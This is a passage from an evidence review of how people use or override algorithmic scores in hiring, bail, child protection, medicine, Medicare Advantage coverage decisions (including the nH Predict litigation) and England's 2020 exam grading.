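Institutions that let researchers experiment on their decisions may already care more than most about human judgement. The admissions trial offers some evidence of this, since the university's leaders wanted to know how sensitive their staff were to the scores. The researchers justified showing some applicants a lower score partly by arguing that no score could eliminate anyone by itself. They could not have argued this at a university that automatically rejected everyone who scored below 4, and an ethics board might have refused permission. Such experiments are therefore easiest to approve where the score is least likely to decide the outcome.

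Georgia State had also invested heavily in its advisers before anyone studied their discretion. But the ten other institutions agreed to the same trial, and several struggled to set up the advising it required. Agreeing to take part evidently did not guarantee that staff had time to use their judgement.

The other two trials had a different purpose. PSG chose to send three times as many applicants to the AI as to its recruiters, and the Swedish trial tested a way to use fewer readings by radiologists, who are in short supply. AJMC quotes the trial's lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists and free them for other clinical work. Neither organisation was protecting every kind of judgement its staff exercised. PSG also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended, but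 he and Henkel state that the company had no role in the analysis.

All the institutions kept a person in charge of the final decision, though not all of them protected discretion in general. This is partly due to the trial method. A trial needs staff who can still do the work without the software, and an employer that has already dismissed its screeners has no one for the comparison group. An insurer that penalises staff for departing from a prediction would also gain little from inviting researchers to measure the effect.

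Scores may matter more in other settings. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores that Virginia introduced in its criminal courts for its own purposes. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But the judges remained lenient towards young defendants, whose scores were often high, and they used the scores less over time.

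## Records of overrides and their results

Most organisations never run a trial, but many record what software recommended and what their staff then did. These records can cover hundreds of thousands of decisions, and they show fairly easily whether people still depart from a score. It is much harder to establish whether departing from the score helps, because nobody sees what would have happened if the same person had followed it.

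### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* covers 15 firms that introduced a job test for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm rated 48 per cent of them green, 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

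The test reached different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired in the same month with and without it, after allowing for lasting differences between sites. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer, or about 14 per cent longer counting only those who had already left. Tenure matters to these firms because they pay for weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days.

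Managers kept using their own judgement. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception each time a manager hires someone ahead of a better-rated applicant who goes unhired, and divide the total by the most exceptions she could have made. Suppose ten green applicants and five lower-rated yellow ones compete for three jobs, and she hires two greens and one yellow. She has made eight exceptions, one for each green left unhired. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, so her exception rate is 27 per cent. The average in the firms was 22 per cent, and some managers consistently made many more exceptions than others.

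Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above the average, their hires stayed about 6 per cent less time than those of other managers at the same site who had similar applicants. The difference between managers at the 90th and 10th percentiles was about 15 per cent. The test also lengthened tenure less where managers overruled it more, by about 26 per cent at a site with an average exception rate but about 9 per cent at a site one standard deviation higher. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better.

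Nobody assigned exception rates at random, so other explanations are possible. The records do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Some managers might also have had unusually weak green applicants. The researchers therefore compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants from the same pool whom the firm passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds chosen before them and about 4 per cent longer than the yellows, though the estimate for yellows is imprecise. This check is incomplete because the applicants hired later may have been the best of those passed over.

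Managers may also care about more than tenure. The test hardly predicted output per hour, so a manager looking for fast workers had some reason to ignore it. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, and the estimates rule out all but a very small gain. However, output per hour doesn't measure whether a call-centre worker was polite or solved the customer's problem. The managers also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

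These results don't prove that the firms should have banned exceptions. A manager's first few exceptions may be her best, and the study compares managers with one another rather than with decisions based on the test alone.

### Bail judges and the people they detained

Angelova and colleagues compared the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large US city with those of an algorithm deciding alone. The judges decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 with the help of risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

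By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ended. This gives a clear test of whether an override helped, but nobody can apply it directly to defendants who stayed in jail (the selective labels problem). The researchers estimated what those defendants would have done in four steps:

1. They took all the defendants at or below a certain risk score. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random among the judges on a shift, so each judge's share of this group was similar.
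2. For each judge, they plotted the percentage of the group she released against the percentage of those released who then missed court or faced a new arrest.
3. They drew a line through the judges' points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The value there estimates the failure rate if the court had released the whole group, which is what the algorithm would do with a cut-off at that score.
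4. They repeated this for other scores, which gave the algorithm's failure rate at each release rate, and compared every judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

Judges' overrides raised the failure rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, by 2.4 percentage points on average. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The second estimate is plausible because the failure rate was 15.9 per cent among the defendants whom judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody had been released.

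The standard error on the 90 per cent is 6.1 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The method also relies on extending a line beyond most of the data. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone else, 87 per cent still did worse than the algorithm.

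A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, so luck does not seem to explain who did well. To study the better judges, the researchers used a broader group than the 10 per cent, counting every judge they could not confidently class as worse than the algorithm. These judges resembled the others in years of experience and political affiliation. They also overrode recommendations about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in this group.

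The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered must have helped. The remaining judges did worse than the model. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The others also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

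Good and bad judges overrode at similar rates, so a court could not have identified its best judges by counting overrides. In the hiring study, by contrast, frequent exceptions were associated with worse results.

The bail results may also understate how much human judgment can add in other jobs. The judges usually decided from a written report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes, while a teacher may have known a pupil for a year.

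### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

People can follow a recommendation without learning anything from it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 and recommended that judges not require money for release from defendants at low or moderate risk. Court officers could already tell judges the risk level, and the law did not change how they calculated it. If judges used recommendations only as information, this one should have made no difference.

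Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for the defendants the recommendation covered, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which may explain part of this increase, but Albright estimates that they had already done so in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants close to the cut-off. Lenient decisions also became about 15 percentage points more common for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could identify as low-risk without a score.

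Albright's explanation is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed it can put some of the blame on the legislature. This differs from the model of recommendations as defaults, in which people fear extra blame for departing from advice. The results fit Albright's account, but Albright did not measure blame directly, and judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. The effort of overriding can hardly have mattered, because a judge only had to give a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

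The legislature had considerable discretion in setting the rule's threshold. Before the law, judges made lenient decisions in 32 per cent of cases, but the new rule recommended leniency in 90 per cent. With the same risk scores and a stricter threshold, the legislature could have pushed judges towards harsher decisions.

### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found better judgement among the hotline workers of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. Some high-scoring reports also carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate these.

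A technical fault then produced some wrong scores, most of them only slightly wrong, which an experimenter could not ethically have done on purpose. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones on the workers' screens.

The workers had been paying attention to the tool. They investigated 58 per cent of the reports that warranted the flag before the tool arrived and 71 per cent afterwards. But they investigated only 66 per cent of the reports that carried the flag, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing that a score was too low than too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. If a report warranted the flag, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw.

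These departures probably helped. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others. No such comparison exists for the reports that hotline workers turned away. Hotline workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged reports, so they reduced the harm from the fault but did not eliminate it.

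The workers could correct for the fault without knowing about it, because they heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, which were right even when the score was wrong. This gave them a much greater advantage over the software than the bail judges had. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

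In another study of the same workers, Cheng and colleagues reported that the workers reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The last row below comes from their breakdown of risk levels and shows what would have happened if the county had investigated only the children in the mandatory category.

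| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory category only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Under the tool alone, more children would have been investigated than under the workers, which makes its 17.9-point gap hard to compare with theirs. But the tool's gap would still have been wider than the workers' if it had selected only the mandatory category, a much smaller group. The workers' gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced. They prevented the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations but did not narrow the existing gap.

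It remains unclear whether the workers predicted risk better than the tool. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate. With the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They add that the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so the tool's measure of accuracy may be the wrong way to compare the two.

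Human judgement does not always reduce racial gaps. *Better Together?* reports a field experiment in which giving child-protection staff access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may have led staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

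There is less evidence about overrides in schools. Juan Perdomo and colleagues used nearly ten years of data to evaluate a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the results were also consistent with no effect. The researchers argue that schools could target help just as efficiently using information about a pupil's school and district, without scoring each pupil.

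A small effect on graduation could mean that teachers ignored the warnings, already knew which pupils were in trouble, or followed the warnings but had no effective help to offer. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what teachers planned before seeing the score and what they did afterwards. The advising records at Georgia State lacked similar information.

### Why clinicians override so many alerts

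Clinicians still go against software, usually overriding most of its alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient or repeat what the clinician has already considered. Designers have reason to accept false alarms, because missing a dangerous prescription is usually worse than interrupting a doctor unnecessarily.

Suppose that ten out of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and that the software flags all ten and 90 safe ones. A doctor who makes no mistakes will override 90 of the 100 alerts. A doctor who overrides 95 must have let through at least five of the ten dangerous prescriptions, even though the two override rates look much the same on a manager's chart.

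Studies of treatment guidelines come closer to showing whether clinicians' departures help. Abaluck and co-authors, cited by Angelova and colleagues, studied treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many physicians decided no better than chance. But Finkelstein and co-authors found that physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. They may have known when a guideline did not suit them, but the finding does not show that departing from it made them healthier.

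### Losing the skill to judge unaided

People can usefully override software only if they can still do the task without it. A 2025 Polish study raised the possibility that doctors lose this ability. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors in the study detected an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before they began to use AI routinely and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

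The main objection is that the study only compared results before and after AI came into routine use, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the meantime. After that point, the patients doctors examined without AI may also have differed from those they examined with it. The review therefore presents the result as a reason for further research, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

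*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of the idea at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

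| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement after losing the software mostly because the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start performed most of the examinations in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times those at the beginning (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Pedersen and colleagues therefore found no clear sign that the doctors had lost or gained skill.

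The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. That is below the confidence intervals for both the less experienced Norwegian doctors and the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced), so the Norwegian results are evidence against a loss as large as Poland's. This evidence is inconclusive because polyps are not the same measure as adenomas, every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

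People who learn a task with software from the start could be affected differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so the difference could easily reflect individual differences between them rather than their training.

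## Audits and court records from health insurance

Most of what outsiders know about health insurers' software comes from lawsuits, a Senate inquiry and federal audits. These reveal internal documents and sworn statements that insurers would be unlikely to publish, but they seldom show what a reviewer would have decided if the software had produced a different result. Nearly all the evidence concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people entitled to Medicare. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so they keep more of it when they pay for less care.

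### The insurer's reviewer and the patient's doctor

At least two people use judgement before an insurer pays for a stay in a nursing facility. The treating clinician examines the patient and recommends the stay, and the insurer's reviewer decides whether the plan will cover it. Automation can narrow either person's discretion. If software rejected requests without human review, the reviewer would lose her discretion, but the clinician would have as much as under an equally strict human reviewer. If the insurer instead used software to flag more requests for review, its reviewers would decide more cases and clinicians would decide fewer.

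Clinicians keep their formal discretion when an insurer refuses to pay, because the insurer cannot forbid treatment. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. For patients who cannot afford this, the insurer's decision usually determines whether they get the care.

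UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements by its executives, describes about 2,000 naviHealth nurses and therapists who may approve care but not deny it. Most of them are care coordinators, who follow patients already in a facility. Only about 122 doctors, called medical directors, can deny care. A coordinator who doubts that a patient still needs a facility has to refer the case to one of these doctors. Coordinators have formal discretion only to approve care, but they also choose many of the cases in which a doctor might deny it.

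### How nH Predict enters a decision

naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, applies to skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The company's sworn account, with one detail from HEALTH CARE un-covered about the data, gives this sequence:

1. The software compares the patient with a database of about six million others. It estimates how many days the patient will stay, how far they will recover, and what help they will need at home.
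2. The coordinator uses the estimates to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by ordering safety equipment. They also help her set the date on which she will review whether the patient still needs the facility, although she has the final say over that date.
3. On the review date, she collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director.
4. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria, such as whether the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only in a facility. If the answer is no, coverage ends, and the patient can appeal.

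Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, swore that the company does not use nH Predict to deny care and that only medical directors make such decisions. Even if that is accurate, the prediction can still affect who loses coverage by helping to set when coverage is reviewed. Suppose the software predicts 17 days for a patient who needs 25. If the review is on day 17, the coordinator must approve more days or refer the case to someone who can deny the extra days. If the review were on day 25, the question would not come up until the patient was ready to leave.

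Targets could strengthen that effect. STAT, the health news site that first exposed the algorithm, reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told staff to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length, then narrowed the margin to 1 per cent. HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes the 1 per cent target to internal company documents and says staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 3 per cent is about 14 hours and 1 per cent is about five. If the company applied the target to a coordinator's average across patients, she could let one patient stay three days longer than predicted when another left three days early.

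UnitedHealth replies that coordinators' targets are irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. They do lack that formal power, but when a patient reaches the predicted day, a coordinator can either approve more time and move away from her target, or refer the case and perhaps stay close to it. The penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model applies only to mistakes, whereas under a length-of-stay target extra days count against the coordinator even when the patient plainly needed them, so being sure of her judgement would not protect her.

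The reporting shows that staff were under pressure but does not measure how they responded. Comparing referrals before and after the margin narrowed from 3 to 1 per cent could show this. If coordinators referred more patients close to the predicted day after the change, and the patients were similar in both periods, the target would be the likely reason.

nH Predict also had a part in prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Druga stated that from 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing care to a medical director. The company maintains that its medical directors never relied on the tool to deny these requests. In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the subcommittee's majority staff describe a January 2022 presentation about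 naviHealth in which a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. That suggests a larger role than planning for discharge. However, a presentation is weak evidence of how a medical director decided any particular case.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict instead of physicians to deny care. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits in this way, but the court has not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

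In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealthcare's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. The court may therefore have to decide what it means for a physician to make a decision, but it will not decide whether each patient needed more care. A physician who signed every denial but simply followed the prediction would have formal discretion but almost no effective discretion.

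The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, settled a dispute over evidence by requiring the company to hand over documents about how it developed nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it assessed, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. It may withhold the source code and the underlying data and rules. The company argued that coordinators cannot deny care, but the court considered the coordinators' records directly relevant. The court left the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later.

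The plaintiffs also argue in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, that premiums paid for a promised review of claims and that members would not have paid as much had they known nH Predict would replace it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the central allegations.

| Claim | Basis | Position in October 2026 |
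|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced physicians in decisions to deny care | Allegation by the plaintiffs | The company denies it, and the court has not ruled on it |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the prediction or risk discipline | Reporting based on internal documents | The court has ordered the company to produce the relevant staff records |
| Only physicians deny care, and they do not rely on nH Predict | Sworn statement by a naviHealth executive | Nobody has tested it at trial |
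| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 | Finding by Senate majority staff from company documents | The finding does not establish the cause |

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

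### Cigna's one-second reviews

The dispute over Cigna's PxDx system concerns a much simpler kind of automation. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to the plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. Cigna has replied that the system checks whether the codes on claims for common, low-cost procedures match its published coverage policies. The company says this speeds up payment to doctors and cannot deny anyone care, because the check happens after treatment.

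Both accounts could be true. A doctor who rejects a claim every second cannot have read the patients' files. (Researchers studying medical alerts counted a dismissal in under one second as automatic.) But if a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing the test code with the diagnosis code may leave nothing for a doctor to judge. The important judgement is then made when someone chooses which diagnoses to list, which is rule-level discretion. The doctor's signature would suggest an individual assessment that did not take place, and nobody would notice a patient whose unusual condition justified the test. That patient might already have had the test and could still face the bill.

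Cigna describes PxDx as applying a written rule, whereas nH Predict makes estimates from data. A court finding that one insurer's doctors had stopped using their own judgement would therefore not show whether the other insurer's doctors had done the same.

### What the federal audit found

The inspector general of the US health department examined decisions by 19 Medicare Advantage insurers on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which appeared in June, reports that the insurers denied 12 per cent of requests in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed against 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of those. For every 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

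| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved at first | 880 |
| Denied at first | 120 |
| Denied, then appealed | 22 |
| Overturned on appeal | 21 |
| Denied and never appealed | 98 |

Insurers reversed 95 per cent of appealed denials, but this is not an error rate for all denials. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, about 17 per cent of all denials were wrong if the 98 untested ones were all right. The share rises to about 99 per cent if all 98 were wrong, and the audit's percentages are consistent with any rate in between.

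People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, or at least a doctor or relative willing to argue for them. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or unable to wait for an answer. Some reversals may not reflect a mistake by the first reviewer, because an appeal can bring in records the reviewer never received, and an insurer may decide that paying for a short stay is cheaper than contesting it. The inspector general concludes more cautiously that some patients were initially denied approval for care they needed, and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern.

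The "90 per cent error rate" cited in accounts of the Lokken case has the same weakness, but more severely. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned. They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and leave 998 decisions untested.

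naviHealth handled half of the requests in the audit. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent at insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 per cent at other contractors. Of every 120 denials, about 70 therefore came from naviHealth. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of its denials when patients appealed.

The audit is good evidence that naviHealth's denials seldom survived an appeal, but it cannot show whether nH Predict made them better or worse. HEALTH CARE un-covered takes the reversals as a sign of what happens when an algorithm influences decisions, which is hard to accept given the dates. If Druga's statement is correct, naviHealth had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests 13 months before the month the inspector general examined. The audit also did not cover decisions to end a stay already under way, for which naviHealth says it still uses the tool.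 Insurers that hire naviHealth may also have different patients or stricter policies.

According to the company, naviHealth's medical directors assessed each of these cases individually and made every denial themselves. If so, physicians made the decisions that insurers later overturned 97 per cent of the time on appeal, which casts doubt on the idea that a physician's involvement is enough to protect patients. The physicians may have had incomplete records, too little time or overly strict instructions, and removing the software would fix none of these problems.

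The differences between insurers also suggest that people used a good deal of discretion. All the insurers had to follow Medicare's coverage rules, yet their denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent. Some of this variation must come from differences in their members and the requests they received. The rest would reflect choices by reviewers or the people who instructed them. Insurers and their contractors refused 40 per cent of requests for patients who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. The inspector general recommends finding out why. One possibility is a general assumption that nursing home residents already have enough care, which would act as an unwritten rule.

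### When software only approves

Insurers often answer criticism by saying that their software only approves requests and that people make every denial. Automatic approval can give patients a quick answer and let reviewers concentrate on difficult cases. But an insurer that chooses which requests to approve automatically also chooses which ones its reviewers will scrutinise.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves the 800 that look safest and sends the other 200 to reviewers, who deny 120. The insurer then raises the threshold for automatic approval, so that the software approves only 600. Reviewers now see another 200 requests and deny 30 of them. Total denials rise from 120 to 150 because the insurer changed the threshold, even though a person signs every denial and the reviewers are as strict as before.

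The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that CVS, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, considered the financial effects of these choices. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. In another CVS programme, the suggestion was to focus on requests with "a significant probability to be denied". By 2022, CVS had shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the company would lose too much in savings.

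CVS denied a fairly stable share of requests for care after a hospital stay over the period the Senate staff examined. The number of these requests that it put through prior authorisation rose by 57.5 per cent, while its membership grew by about 40 per cent. Reviews per member therefore rose by about 12 per cent, and denials per member must have risen by about as much. The denial rate alone does not show this increase, just as an override rate does not cover applicants whom no recruiter sees.

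Software meant to help with approvals can also lead reviewers to deny more. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested what it called an "Auto Authorization Model". According to an internal committee's minutes, handling became faster and denials increased, with the additional denials due to evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If that evidence was sound, the model improved decisions by the insurer's own standards. It may also have drawn attention to reasons for refusal without doing as much to find reasons for approval. The minutes are not enough to settle this, because the number of denials does not show whether the patients needed the care.

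UnitedHealthcare approved a different tool, "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization", in April 2021. A doctor or nurse still had to verify that the main evidence was acceptable, but in tests the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes. If reviewers had used that time to weigh the patient's circumstances, rather than to search through files, the tool reduced human judgement even though a person remained in charge. Recording which documents reviewers opened before and after the change would help show how they had used the time.

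UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The Minnesota court cited the increase when it ordered the company to produce older documents. The timing is consistent with automation leading to more denials, but naviHealth had been working for UnitedHealthcare since July 2019, and the company introduced several other changes while the rate was rising. The pandemic may also have made 2020 an unusual starting point.

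At Humana, people seem to have raised the denial rate with little help from software. The company's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs, grew by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022. During this period, Humana trained its reviewers to think of these hospitals as a "high-cost intervention" and to put "surprise questions" to the doctors who recommended them. Senate staff had no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. Part of the increase may also be a return to normal, since the company had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic. Still, the training shows that an insurer can steer its reviewers' judgement through instructions alone.

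If reviewers know that the software approves the easy cases, they may assume that any case that reaches them should be denied. The Senate staff raise a related concern, that reviewers may feel pressure to rubber-stamp the software's conclusions even if it can only approve. An insurer could test whether reviewers make this assumption by sending them an unmarked random sample of requests that its software would have approved. If reviewers denied many of these, they might be looking for reasons to refuse whatever reached them, or the software might approve too many requests.

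Insurers could also use predictions to decide which denials to defend. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed how to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use that information to correct likely mistakes before patients had to appeal. It could also approve care only for patients likely to appeal, which would reduce appeals without helping the other patients. The documents show only that the group explored the idea.

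### Medicare's own pilot

The traditional Medicare programme, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has required prior authorisation for few services. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, or roughly one for every hundred people. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions that year, almost two for each member. A doctor in the traditional programme could therefore usually treat patients on her own judgement and bill for it.

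In January 2026, Medicare began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot for selected services in six states. Private contractors use AI to help review requests and earn a share of the savings. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, as some state laws also require of private insurers.

Under the pilot, treating clinicians can lose effective discretion if reviewers refuse requests or if doctors and patients decide that asking is not worth the trouble.

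If doctors provide less of a service under the pilot, the drop alone cannot show how much AI contributed, because Medicare introduced the approval requirement and the AI-assisted reviews together. A contractor without AI might reduce use just as much, since paperwork and waiting can discourage requests whether a person or AI reviews them. CVS's records support this possibility, as the company found that its savings grew consistently when it required more prior authorisations.

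To isolate the effect of AI, Medicare would need to compare three groups of otherwise similar patients: one without prior authorisation, one with reviews by people alone, and one with reviews by people using AI. If doctors gave, for example, 100 injections for back pain in the first group, 87 in the second and 85 in the third, prior authorisation would account for 13 of the 15 fewer injections and AI for two. Medicare would also have to pay contractors on the same terms in both review groups, because contractors who earn a share of the savings have a reason to refuse more requests with or without AI.

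Lower use may or may not be good for patients. Medicare set up the pilot to prevent unnecessary injections, and some of those that patients did not receive in this example would probably have been unnecessary, but others might have relieved pain. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow the patients who went without and see whether they recovered anyway, turned to other treatments or returned later in worse condition.

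## Cases from schools, universities and employers

Exam regulators, school districts and employers have also had to explain their formulas in public, usually after an outcry or a lawsuit. These cases are not a random sample, because a formula that works well rarely ends up in court, and neither does a bad one if the people it harms never find out. The cases can show how people lose discretion and who gains it, but not how often this happens.

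### England's 2020 exam grades

When the government cancelled England's summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award grades. The most important exams were A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which decide many university places. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) explains that, for each subject, schools had to send the exam boards the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a rank order of the pupils within each grade.

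Taken together, the teachers' grades were well above the results of earlier years, and some schools were more generous than others. Ofqual therefore standardised them with a statistical model, which Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls the direct centre-level performance approach (a "centre" is a school or college). For most A-level classes, the model used the teachers' ranking but not their grades:

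1. The exam boards took the spread of grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. They adjusted it if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than those previous pupils.
3. They gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. They set grade boundaries for the whole country so that national results stayed close to those of earlier years.

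The adjustment in the second step was, for each grade,

adjusted share = past share + r × (q − p)

Here q is the share of this year's pupils who would get the grade if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar earlier results, p is the same figure for the school's previous pupils, and r is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

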